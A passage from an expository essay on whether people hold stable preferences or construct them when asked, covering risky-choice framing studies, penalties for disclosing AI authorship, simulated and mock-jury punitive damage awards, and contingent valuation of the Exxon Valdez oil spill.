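$$-\sqrt{400}=-20 \quad\text{against}\quad -\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600}\approx -16.3$$

People prefer the sure option in the first comparison and the gamble in the second. They also tend to give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences.

If this is right, people come to the question with fairly stable attitudes to gains and to losses, but without a view on whether the survivors are a gain or the dead are a loss. They get that view from the wording.

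Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to a view of two mountains whose relative height seems to change as a traveller moves. Mountains have a true height, and a preference can also have a fact behind it that doesn't depend on the framing, as another of their problems shows. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, most chose a sure gain of 240 dollars over a 25 per cent chance of gaining 1,000. In the second, most chose a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars over a sure loss of 750. Together, the two popular answers give a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. The two unpopular answers give a 25 per cent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 750, which is better in every respect. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined bets to another group, all 86 people chose the better one.

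Those people surely preferred more money to less before anyone asked, and the combined description let them see which option gave them more. No such description is known for the disease problem. Kahneman and Tversky report that people who saw that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problem, they still wanted the sure option in the version about saving lives and the gamble in the version about avoiding deaths, and they also wanted to be consistent.

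### How large the effect is

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (99 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original. The new effect corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points between the two wordings, where Tversky and Kahneman had found 50. The result hardly varied between samples and did not depend on whether people took part online or in a laboratory.

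A smaller framing effect is easier to explain as random error. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four problems of this kind, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, participants chose the sure option 76 per cent of the time when the problem was about gains and 52 per cent of the time when it was about losses, so a majority chose it both times. If talk of losses merely confused people and made them choose more randomly, their answers would move towards 50 per cent in the same way, even if their preferences hadn't changed. But confusion alone can't turn a majority into a minority, and in the original experiment only 22 per cent chose the sure option when the problem was about losses.

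Another weakness of the problem is that both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of lives has no reason to prefer either. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that such a person can choose either programme under either wording without being irrational. The wording could break the tie without contradicting any stored value.

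Ties probably do not fully explain the effect, because Tversky and Kahneman found a similar one where the options were not equal. Most people preferred a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives (an average of 7.5 deaths) to an 8 per cent chance of losing 100 (an average of 8). Other people were told that the disease threatened lives only if a particular virus carried it, which had a 10 per cent chance. If it did, one programme would certainly lose 75 lives and the other had an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. The overall odds are identical, but these people preferred the second programme.

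### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two wordings may not be equivalent in ordinary English. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, because some of the others might survive too. Likewise, they may take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the sure option is better under the first wording than under the second, and people who change their choice are responding sensibly to different offers. This is an example of Fischhoff's point that people may evaluate something other than what the researcher had in mind.

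Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 per cent of his participants chose the sure option when it was described as saving lives and 26 per cent when it was described as costing them. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. The gap was half as large, but the reduction was not statistically significant, with only about 38 people in each group.

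Two other psychologists, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, repeated the test with about 98 people per group. They reported a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added (Joe and Leif, 2013, *Exactly*). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also ran the problem with "exactly" in class every year. Among 250 of his students, 63 per cent chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 lives, but only 25 per cent did when it was described as letting 400 people die.

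Mandel also asked people how they had understood the number. Most had read it as "at least" and some as exact, and only the "at least" group showed a framing effect. This supports his account, but participants picked their own reading, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read the problem. McKenzie and colleagues doubt the account because framing effects also occur with sums of money, where "at least" is not a plausible reading.

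Even with "exactly", the description of the sure option includes only the 200 who live or the 400 who die, while the description of the gamble includes both possible results. To address this, DeKay varied whether the description of each programme mentioned people living, people dying or both. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the gamble.

| What the descriptions mention | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
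|---|---|---|
| Usual problem | 23.8 | 47.5 |
| Both sides of both programmes | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Good side of the sure option, bad side of the gamble | 11.3 | 20.7 |
| Bad side of the sure option, good side of the gamble | 62.0 | 82.3 |

In the third row, for example, people compared "200 people are saved" with a two-thirds chance that nobody is saved. In the fourth, they compared "400 people are not saved" with a one-third chance that everybody is. Both pairs are worded in terms of saving, yet the share choosing the gamble rose from 11 to 62 per cent. Changing "saved" to "die" while mentioning the same parts of the outcomes never moved that share by more than about 20 points. The thoughts a description brings to mind seem to matter more than whether it is worded as a gain or a loss. This is awkward for prospect theory, which, as DeKay notes, doesn't specify how people should treat a phrase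 like "400 people will not be saved".

The last two rows are weaker evidence of construction than they look. Someone who learns only that a programme has a two-thirds chance of saving nobody has to guess what happens the rest of the time. The second row uses full descriptions, and there the effect shrinks from about 24 points to 10. Earlier studies with full descriptions had usually found no effect, but most had fewer than 100 people, while DeKay had 477 for this comparison.

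When the descriptions are complete, about one choice in ten still depends on the wording, and possibly more if the wording moved some people in the opposite direction. The other nine could reflect settled preferences, but people could equally be constructing the same answer from either description. DeKay suggests that the remaining effect comes from shades of meaning: "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "nobody will die". A statistical model with this one adjustment accounted for nearly all of the remaining effect.

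### What a speaker's wording reveals

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a measuring cup filled to the halfway line. People are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence that it used to be full. In another study, people describing a research team that had succeeded in 30 out of 50 projects were more likely to mention the successes if they had read that the team was impressive, and the failures if they had read that it was not. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes" than to one with "20 failures" may therefore be responding to real information about the team.

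This is a strong objection to many framing experiments. A shopper who sees minced beef labelled 10 per cent fat might reasonably suspect it is fattier than most, because people tend to mention what there is a lot of. The disease problem is harder to explain this way, because both programmes get the same kind of wording. The word "saved" would have to hint that the sure programme is the better one, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that it does.

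For the disease problem, they rely instead on incomplete preferences, which Krantz also thought likely. A person may want to be certain of rescuing somebody and also want to give everyone a chance, without having decided which matters more. Someone who hasn't decided can choose A under one description and D under another without breaking a commitment.

McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both versions of a slightly changed disease problem, one after the other. The sure option got 71 per cent of choices when it was described as saving lives and 55 per cent when it was described as costing lives, and about a fifth of people changed their answer between versions. The researchers then showed the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who had changed their answer rated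 this 1.3 on average, and the rest rated it 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency hardly affected these ratings.

Kahneman and Tversky had said that people want to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In an earlier study by Deborah Frisch, between 47 and 69 per cent of the people who showed the effect agreed afterwards that the two versions deserved the same answer. The newer figures are limited to the 53 per cent of participants who passed a hard comprehension question. Still, if a person looks at both descriptions together and stands by both answers, it is more likely that their values don't settle the matter than that they are misreporting a stored preference.

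### The same work with a different author

Experiments on AI labels look much like framing experiments. Researchers take one poem or picture, tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did, and compare the two groups' ratings.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans describe 16 experiments of this kind on creative writing, with 27,491 participants. People rated a piece lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. The business school Michigan Ross puts the average drop at 6.2 per cent. The text stayed the same within each comparison, as Raj explains in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, so the drop doesn't measure how well AI writes. People who believed an AI was involved also found the writing less authentic, which seems to explain the lower ratings.

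Labelling pictures as made by AI has a similar effect. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, pools experiments published between 2017 and 2024. The AI label had a small negative effect on people's emotional responses and valuations (27 studies), and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in the work (26 studies).

"By a person" and "by an AI" describe two different outcomes, whereas "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same one, so these results are not failures of description invariance. In the notation, a frame changes the method $m$ but not the outcome $x$. A label does change $x$, because a work with a known author is a pair $(w, a)$, where $w$ is the text or image and $a$ is whoever made it. A reader can consistently value $(w, \text{person})$ above $(w, \text{AI})$, just as a museum can value an original above a flawless copy.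 For example, a poem about grief may matter to readers partly because its author grieved.

Klein and colleagues showed people a quotation and credited it to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. People agreed with it more when they thought it was Washington's, by 0.32 standard deviations. This is hardly an error, since the same words can mean different things from different speakers. The effect was stronger in American samples than elsewhere, as one would expect if people were drawing on existing attitudes to the two men. The disease problem, by contrast, produced about the same effect everywhere.

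If the AI penalty comes from a value that people already hold, it should be concentrated among those who hold it. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) reports an experiment consistent with this. People felt less awe at a painting labelled as made by AI than at one labelled as made by a human, although an AI had made both. The whole difference came from participants who believed strongly that creativity is uniquely human.

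Other findings suggest that part of the penalty is not about authorship. The meta-analysis includes six studies of sensory judgements, and PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* reports that the label changes how viewers perceive colour and brightness. Who painted a picture has no bearing on how bright it is, so the label probably causes a general dislike that affects every judgement people are asked to make. The effect is small and rests on few studies. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art made by a human with AI less than human art and more than AI art, but whether they saw the human as the main creator depended largely on which of the two they were comparing it with.

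In RLHF, raters generally know that an AI wrote everything they see. If this lowers the value they place on every response by the same amount $c$, it does not affect pairwise comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences, and $(v(x)-c)-(v(y)-c)=v(x)-v(y)$. The penalty would matter if it were larger for some responses than for others, for example if raters marked down a letter of condolence more than a recipe.

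### Telling a valued fact from a frame

Most label experiments vary only the named author, so they can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of the label's wording. A better experiment would vary both. Everyone would read the same poem, but some would be told that a poet wrote it and others that an AI did, with each fact worded in two equivalent ways. For the AI, the wordings might be "an AI wrote every line" and "no person wrote any line; an AI did". If the penalty for AI authorship is the same under both wordings, people are responding to authorship. Any part of the penalty that changes with the wording is a framing effect.

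That would still not prove that they cared about authorship beforehand. To test that, the researchers would need to ask a random half of the participants some weeks earlier, in an unrelated survey, how much it matters to them who made a work. If their values were already stored, the penalty should be large among those who said it matters a lot and small or absent among those who said it doesn't. Comparing this half with the other would show whether the early survey had created the concern.

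Showing people both labels side by side and asking whether they stand by their different ratings would be a simpler test, but a yes would be poor evidence that the difference reflects a fact they value. Many people in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment stood by different answers to the disease problem, where no fact had changed.

Ana's rating could be split in the same way. The interviewer told her that an AI designed the language, and her 35 may include a dislike of that. If people like her give the language 60 on average when the town's own teenagers invented it, and 35 when an AI did, the 25-point difference comes from who the author is. If the average drops from 35 to 20 when the interviewer says "not designed by any person, but by an AI" instead of "designed by an AI", the 15-point difference comes from the wording.

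## Jurors' anger in ratings and in dollars

People who agree about how bad something is can still look divided if they have to answer on an awkward scale. The best evidence comes from research on American civil juries. When a company has behaved very badly, a jury can make it pay punitive damages, a sum added to compensation to punish the company and deter others. The jury names the sum in dollars, and the results can look arbitrary. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW that a single Alabama judge heard. Jurors in one of them set punitive damages at $4 million, while those in the other gave nothing.

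Juries that differ like this may disagree about how bad the conduct was, or they may be equally angry but translate that anger into different dollar amounts. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested these possibilities by asking people to judge the same cases on different scales.

### Three scales for the same cases

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment in less technical terms. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them 35 dollars each. Each person judged ten short stories in which an injured customer sued a firm, assuming that the firm already owed 200,000 dollars in compensation. Every story had one version with a medium-sized firm and one with a large firm. Four of the stories also varied the seriousness of the injury, which made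 28 versions in all, and each person saw only one version of each story.

Each participant used one of three scales:

- Outrage: how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, from 0 to 6
- Punishment: how severe the firm's punishment should be, from 0 (none) to 6 (extremely severe)
- Dollars: how much the firm should pay in punitive damages

The participants never met as juries, so the researchers simulated juries by drawing twelve answers to a case at random and treating the median as the verdict. They did this for all 28 cases, repeated the process with new juries, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The table shows the typical correlations.

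| Scale | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case that drew the most severe punishment ratings, 95 per cent of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

Different social groups also ranked the cases almost identically for punishment. Men's and women's average ratings had a correlation of 0.97, as did those of Black and white participants, though women were slightly more severe. Individuals within each group still varied a good deal. Some of the agreement was easy to reach because the cases differed so much, with average punishment ratings from about 0.5 for the mildest to about 5 for the worst. But people who answered in dollars judged the same cases, so the choice of cases can't explain why they agreed so much less.

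The punishment juries' ratings even predicted the community's view of the right award better than the dollar juries' awards did. The researchers took the median of everyone's dollar answers to a case as the community's view, and used a formula to convert the ratings into dollars. In the typical case, the dollar juries' awards missed the community's figure by more than twice as much as the converted ratings did. The formula came from the same data, so this comparison probably overstates the ratings' accuracy somewhat.

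### A scale with a zero but no unit

Sunstein and his co-authors trace the problem to the difference between rating scales and dollar scales. A rating scale has a labelled top and bottom, so people have a rough idea where a case belongs. A dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no upper limit, and jurors have no guide to how bad behaviour must be to warrant a million dollars.

Psychologists know this problem from experiments on loudness and brightness. They usually play a standard tone, tell people to call it a number such as 5, and ask them to judge other tones in proportion. If they leave out the standard, people choose their own. One listener may call a tone 200 and a louder one 500, while another calls the same tones 10 and 25. Both hear the second tone as two and a half times as loud, but the first listener's numbers are 20 times as high.

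The same thing can happen on a jury. Suppose three jurors agree exactly on how much punishment four cases deserve. The first juror thinks of one point on the punishment scale as 10,000 dollars, the second as 100,000 and the third as 500,000.

| Case | Rating by all three | First juror | Second juror | Third juror | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
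| B | 2 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| C | 4 | 40,000 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| D | 6 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 3,000,000 | 600,000 |

If a new third juror gives the same ratings as the old one but thinks of a point as 20,000 dollars, the median ratings stay the same, but every median award falls to a fifth of what it was. Case D now gets 120,000 dollars. If the original jury tries case B and the new one tries case D, the milder case gets the larger award, although every juror thinks D is much worse.

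Juror $i$ gives an award of $r_i = k_i\,v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is the rating and $k_i$ is that juror's number of dollars per point. Multiplying ratings by a positive number never changes their order, so the formula for a stored preference allows this distortion. Erratic awards are therefore compatible with every juror having a stored judgment of how bad each case is, though the jurors may not have a stored value for $k_i$.

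The results might also reflect a real disagreement that the rating scale hides and the dollar scale reveals. Two people might both choose 6, for "extremely severe punishment", when one has bankruptcy in mind and the other a bad year. The experiment can't rule this out, but other evidence suggests that people don't hold firm views about the amounts. In other experiments, jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. The plaintiff's demand acts as an anchor, a number that people see before they answer and that pulls their answers towards it. Michael Saks and colleagues found that awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people first learned the average award for such an injury, or saw a few examples. If jurors had firm views about how much a company should suffer, these demands, averages and examples should have influenced them less.

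The dollar awards still varied with the facts of the case. They averaged about $1.01 million against large firms and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, while the size of the firm had no significant effect on either kind of rating. This makes sense, because it takes a bigger fine to hurt a bigger firm. Scale compatibility may also have contributed, since the stories gave the firm's size as its annual profits in dollars. A more serious injury did not affect outrage, but it slightly raised the punishment ratings and raised the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million.

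The two scales sometimes ranked cases differently because of firm size. One case against a large firm had an average punishment rating of 4.92 and a typical award of $1.9 million. Another, against a medium-sized firm, had a rating of 5.02 but a typical award of $500,000. This is weak evidence of construction, though it resembles a preference reversal, because the two questions were not equivalent. A person could, without inconsistency, want slightly less punishment for the large firm and think that inflicting it would take far more money.

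### Judging a case alone or beside another

Real juries usually see one case, but the participants in Texas saw ten. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had everyone judge the first case before seeing the others. People tended to rate a case near the middle of the scale when they judged it alone. Once they could compare cases, they rated the serious ones as more serious and the mild ones as milder.

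The psychologist Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is one explanation for effects like this. Some features are hard to judge in isolation because people don't know what counts as a good or bad value, so people give them little weight until they can compare two options. In his best-known example, people say what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When each person sees only one dictionary, those shown the one that looks new offer more, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few know how many entries to expect. People who see both offer more for the one with 20,000 entries. Hsee calls judging one option alone separate evaluation and judging both together joint evaluation.

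Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, tested the difference on legal cases from different categories. They gave each of 1,035 people, again from Travis County, one of three pairs of cases, each with one physical injury and one financial loss. In one pair, the first case involved a child who ended up in hospital after a childproof safety cap failed, and the second involved a company that sold repainted cars as new. Participants first judged one case on its own, the injury for some and the financial loss for others. They then read the other case, said which deserved more punishment, and judged the second case.

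The median award for an injury, averaged over the three pairs, was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. Ratings of how much punishment the companies deserved followed a similar pattern.

Hsee's hypothesis does not fit this perfectly, since people don't need a second case to know that a child's injury is bad. Sunstein and colleagues think that people judging a case alone compare it with similar cases that come to mind, just as they call an eagle large for a bird and a cabin small for a building. A case about a burned child reminds them of other household accidents rather than fraud, so they don't give extra weight to the fact that it involves an injury unless they see it beside a financial case.

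A rating could change only because the word "severe" had changed its meaning, just as "large" means a different size for an eagle than for a cabin. Sunstein and colleagues argue that the dollar awards rule this out, because a dollar is the same in every case, so comparison must have changed how people felt. But their own earlier experiment suggests that jurors have no fixed number of dollars per unit of anger. To be consistent, someone who has just fined a fraudulent company 2 million dollars and thinks that injuring a child is worse has to go above 2 million. Part of the increase may therefore have come from the first number rather than from a change in feeling.

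Real verdicts contain a hint of the same effect. Eisenberg, in *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, looks for signs of it in court records. Judges see many kinds of cases and a jury sees only one, so judges may be more likely to compare an injury with a fraud. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, report the results: juries set punitive damages at about the same multiple of compensation whether or not the case involved bodily injury, but judges set a much higher multiple in injury cases. We would expect this difference if judges compare cases, but there is no direct evidence that they do, and judges and juries hear different mixes of cases.

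### Which answer is the real one?

Joint evaluation seems more trustworthy, because people who see both cases have more information. Sunstein and colleagues suspect that most people would trust the judgments they make with more context, and would reject the pattern of their separate awards if they could see it. The experiment did not test this. No participant valued the same case both separately and jointly, so none had to choose between the two figures.

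The legal scholar Mark Kelman objects that a wider view is not always better, and Sunstein and colleagues agree. They note that conduct that looks outrageous on its own may seem barely objectionable beside something far worse. A fraud can look trivial next to a murder and still deserve a heavy fine. They also oppose showing juries a few comparison cases, partly because whoever picked the cases could push the award up or down.

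People could value an injury differently depending on whether they compare it with a fraud, a murder or a libel, and there is no reason to treat any one of these comparisons as the right one. This is a serious problem for the idea that joint evaluation reveals what people really think. Separate evaluation doesn't avoid the problem, because people then supply a comparison from memory. Sunstein and colleagues doubt that people have a consistent set of underlying moral intuitions, and think that people construct preferences as they go.

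Joint evaluation is still the better way to find out which of two cases a person thinks is worse, because the person compares them directly. But neither method can be trusted to reveal the right number of dollars. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that such sums express how strongly people feel about an issue and are not economic preferences. On this view, a juror's anger has no true dollar value for either method to find.

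### From simulated juries to real ones

Real jurors deliberate, which might reduce their differences. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* with 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who each made a private judgment before deliberating in one of 509 mock juries. Deliberation made the dollar awards less predictable, because it raised the large ones and lowered the small ones. In 21 per cent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had named beforehand. The juries had much less trouble with a punishment scale.

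These experiments still differed from real trials. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, complains that the evidence was very brief and heavily favoured the plaintiff, and that the defence never proposed a sum of its own. A counterproposal might give jurors a figure to work from. Vidmar also points out that Exxon paid for much of the research and cited it in court while appealing against a punitive award of about 5 billion dollars over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The funding is a reason to be careful with the researchers' suggestion that courts should take these decisions away from juries, but it doesn't explain why people in the same experiment agreed in their ratings and not in their dollar awards.

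The strongest criticism comes from actual verdicts. According to Eisenberg, juries rarely award punitive damages, and the amounts they do award are closely related to the compensation. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida between 1989 and 1998. In 270 Florida cases from a slightly longer period, the median punitive award was 0.7 times the compensation, though the ratio ranged from 0.1 in motor accidents to 6.3 in four cases about the mistreatment of dead bodies. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which cut the Exxon award from 2.5 billion dollars to 500 million, partly out of concern that juries were unpredictable. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, found that the data on real awards did not support that concern.

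In their reply to Eisenberg, Sunstein and colleagues accept that compensation explains 46 to 47 per cent of the variation in punitive awards, but add that this figure is for the logarithms of the awards. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, awards of $10,000 and $1 million are only two units apart, although a company would have to pay 100 times as much for the second.

They also argue that awards can be predictable but inconsistent with one another. A jury that has just decided on compensation can use that sum as a starting point, much as listeners may have used the standard tone in the loudness experiments. But compensation is usually larger in fraud cases than in injury cases, so juries that start from it will tend to punish fraud more heavily even if everyone thinks the injuries are worse. The participants in Texas could also start from a sum, the 200,000 dollars in compensation, yet their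 awards still varied enormously. The researchers suggest that a sum has more influence when jurors have worked it out themselves.

Real verdicts are therefore more orderly than the experiments would suggest, but much of that order seems to come from the compensation figure. This leaves a narrow finding, that people can agree on how to rank cases without agreeing on any dollar amounts.

Suppose Ana and eleven other people each had to fine the company whose AI designed the new language. All twelve might agree that the language is worse than an AI filling the radio with dull songs and much better than one poisoning a river, yet name fines ranging from $1,000 to $10 million. The average would depend mostly on the largest fines. Some developers ask people to rank AI outputs instead of scoring them. Asking the twelve to rank these three outcomes would likewise show that they agree, but not how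 much worse they think poisoning the river is.

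## Putting a price on an oil spill

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. People who fished there or took tourists out could count what they had lost. But many Americans who had never seen the Sound, and never expected to, also minded what the oil did to its birds and beaches. Economists use the term "passive use value" for the value people place on something they don't use. It is hard to measure because these people don't spend money to visit or use the Sound, so market data don't reflect their loss.

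Contingent valuation is a survey method for valuing public goods that nobody sells, such as cleaner air or a safer coast. Researchers describe the good and ask people what they would pay for it. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled, in Ohio v. US Department of the Interior, that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use, and that the department was wrong to rank contingent valuation last among its methods. Counting passive use could greatly increase what polluters owed. One estimate put lost recreation in Prince William Sound at about $4 million, whereas a contingent valuation survey put lost passive use at $2.8 billion.

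Oil spills had happened before, but few people had considered how much preventing one was worth to them, and they had no market price to refer to.

### The Alaska survey

Carson, Mitchell and colleagues designed the survey for the State of Alaska and describe it in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). They spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and questioned 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each.

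The interviewers spent nearly half of that time giving information. They showed maps and photographs, said how many birds had died, and explained that the spill threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction and that bird populations would probably recover within three to five years. They then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound, which would prevent another such spill. Each household would pay a single extra tax. The interviewers told each of four groups a different cost, and people said how they would vote on the plan at that cost.

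| Cost to the household | Would vote for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Everyone then answered the same question about a second amount, higher for those who had said yes and lower for the rest. From the two answers, the researchers estimated that half of all households would pay about $30 or more. They multiplied that amount by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion.

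The researchers tried to err on the low side. They showed no pictures of oiled birds, counted "not sure" as a vote against, and let lukewarm supporters switch to no. They also used the median rather than the average. A cautious estimate of the average from the same votes is $4.87 billion, and another statistical model gives $7.19 billion. Exxon settled before any court had to pick a figure. It paid $1 billion, on top of more than $2 billion it spent responding to the spill and restoring the area.

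These answers were not random, since support fell as the cost rose, and people who expected more damage without the escort ships were willing to pay more. A second national survey two years later, with the same questionnaire, gave almost identical estimates. That is good evidence that the sampling worked, but the estimates would also match if people constructed their votes from the same 20 minutes of information. The second survey also used a new sample, so it can't show that anyone gave the same answer twice.

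Some votes reflected blame for the spill. Roughly 18 per cent of people volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the ships, and they were willing to pay much less than similar people who didn't raise this. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for the objection, median willingness to pay rose from $30 to $37. A person who cares deeply about the Sound but votes no because Exxon should pay is expressing a sincere view about responsibility, not how much they value the Sound.

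### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon hired its own economists. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, tested whether people would pay more to prevent more damage. They asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta about covering ponds of waste oil, where migrating ducks and geese die when they land. One group read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

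| Deaths prevented each year | People | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, a result economists call scope insensitivity. William Desvousges, who led the work, recalls expecting the method to pass such a simple test.

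In a second experiment, about oil spills, people who named their own figure offered more for a programme that dealt only with small spills than for one that dealt with all spills. The method of asking also made a large difference. When the researchers asked whether people would pay $1,000, 34 per cent said yes, but only 3 per cent of those who named their own figure offered that much. The $1,000 in the question may have acted as an anchor.

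If people had an economic value for the birds, it should depend on how many birds their money would save, but an attitude need not depend on the number. Someone who pictures a duck struggling in oil feels pity or anger at the kind of thing that is happening, and the picture is much the same for 2,000 ducks as for 200,000. Like the jurors in Texas, the person then has to express a feeling in dollars without a fixed rule for converting it, and the number of birds need not affect the answer.

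Gregory and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how loosely people attach dollar amounts to such judgments. Participants rated how many times worse or less bad deaths from various causes were than a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, which implies social costs of $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.94. Participants seem to have had a fairly definite view of which deaths were worse, but no view of what each death was worth in dollars.

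The bird results may have another explanation. The economist Michael Hanemann, who worked on the Alaska survey, pointed out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the bird population. A reader who focused on the percentages could reasonably have seen three small problems. This is a fair criticism, but it can't explain similar results elsewhere. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) cites a survey about car safety devices in which people offered only 20 per cent more for three times the reduction in risk.

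Baron thinks people judge how important a type of good is and neglect the amount. This fits the results better than two other explanations. One is that people treat the question as a request for a donation and give what they usually give to a good cause. Baron and a colleague tested this by telling people that the size of the programme was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay their share. People were no more sensitive to quantity than before. The other explanation is that people are buying the pleasure of having helped. But ratings of importance, which involve no giving, are also insensitive to quantity, and Bishop (2018) finds little evidence that good feelings cause this insensitivity.

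### Cleaner air or a better computer

Insensitivity to quantity does not by itself reverse anyone's preferences. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) looked for reversals between environmental improvements and consumer goods. Slovic summarises one experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. Of these people, 41 per cent chose cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer.

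Slovic attributes the choice of cleaner air over better computers to prominence, since people can give nobler reasons for wanting clean air. People still put a higher price on the better computers, presumably because everyone knows that better computers cost more. A vague question about value can't easily explain the reversal, because Irwin and colleagues' choice questions included "For which of the two improvements would you pay more?"

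In at least one comparison of this kind, however, people put far higher prices on a public good than their choices implied. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, which covers 22 studies, changes of context affect stated prices less than they affect choices, because naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost. That helps them price a computer, but they have no similar purchase to think of when pricing clean air or an unspoiled coast.

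*Improving Accuracy and Reducing Cost of Environmental Benefit Assessments* (Schulze, McClelland and colleagues, 1993) proposes that values can be more or less "crystallized". If a person has thought about a value often enough, or declared it by buying the thing, the wording of a question will probably not change it. The paper also describes an experiment with an unfamiliar experience, tasting a very bitter liquid. Before trying it, people said they would pay $2.60 on average to avoid it, with a variance of 15.80. After a taste, the average was $2.27 and the variance only 5.06. An auction with real money then lowered the average to $1.95 but did not reduce the variance further. People seem to have learned more from tasting the liquid than from the auction, and a survey about a distant oil spill gives them neither kind of practice.

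Uncertainty also inflates the total. Suppose everyone truly values a clean beach at $10, but half of them overstate this by $20 and the other half understate it by $20. The first half will say $30. The second half would say minus $10, but the survey doesn't accept negative answers, so they say zero. The average answer is $15, which is 50% more than the true value, even though everyone had a stored preference and the errors were symmetrical.

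### The dispute over scope

Defenders of the method could reply that saving the first 2,000 birds matters most, so people don't offer much more for the rest. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, rely on a test that allows for this. If $A$ and $B$ are two wilderness areas, a person's willingness to pay (WTP) should satisfy

$$\text{WTP}(A) + \text{WTP}(B \text{ once } A \text{ is protected}) = \text{WTP}(A \text{ and } B)$$

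apart from a small adjustment for the money already spent. Someone who would pay $20 for the first area and then another $5 for the second should pay about $25 for both. The second area can be worth much less than the first, and the sum still has to come out right.

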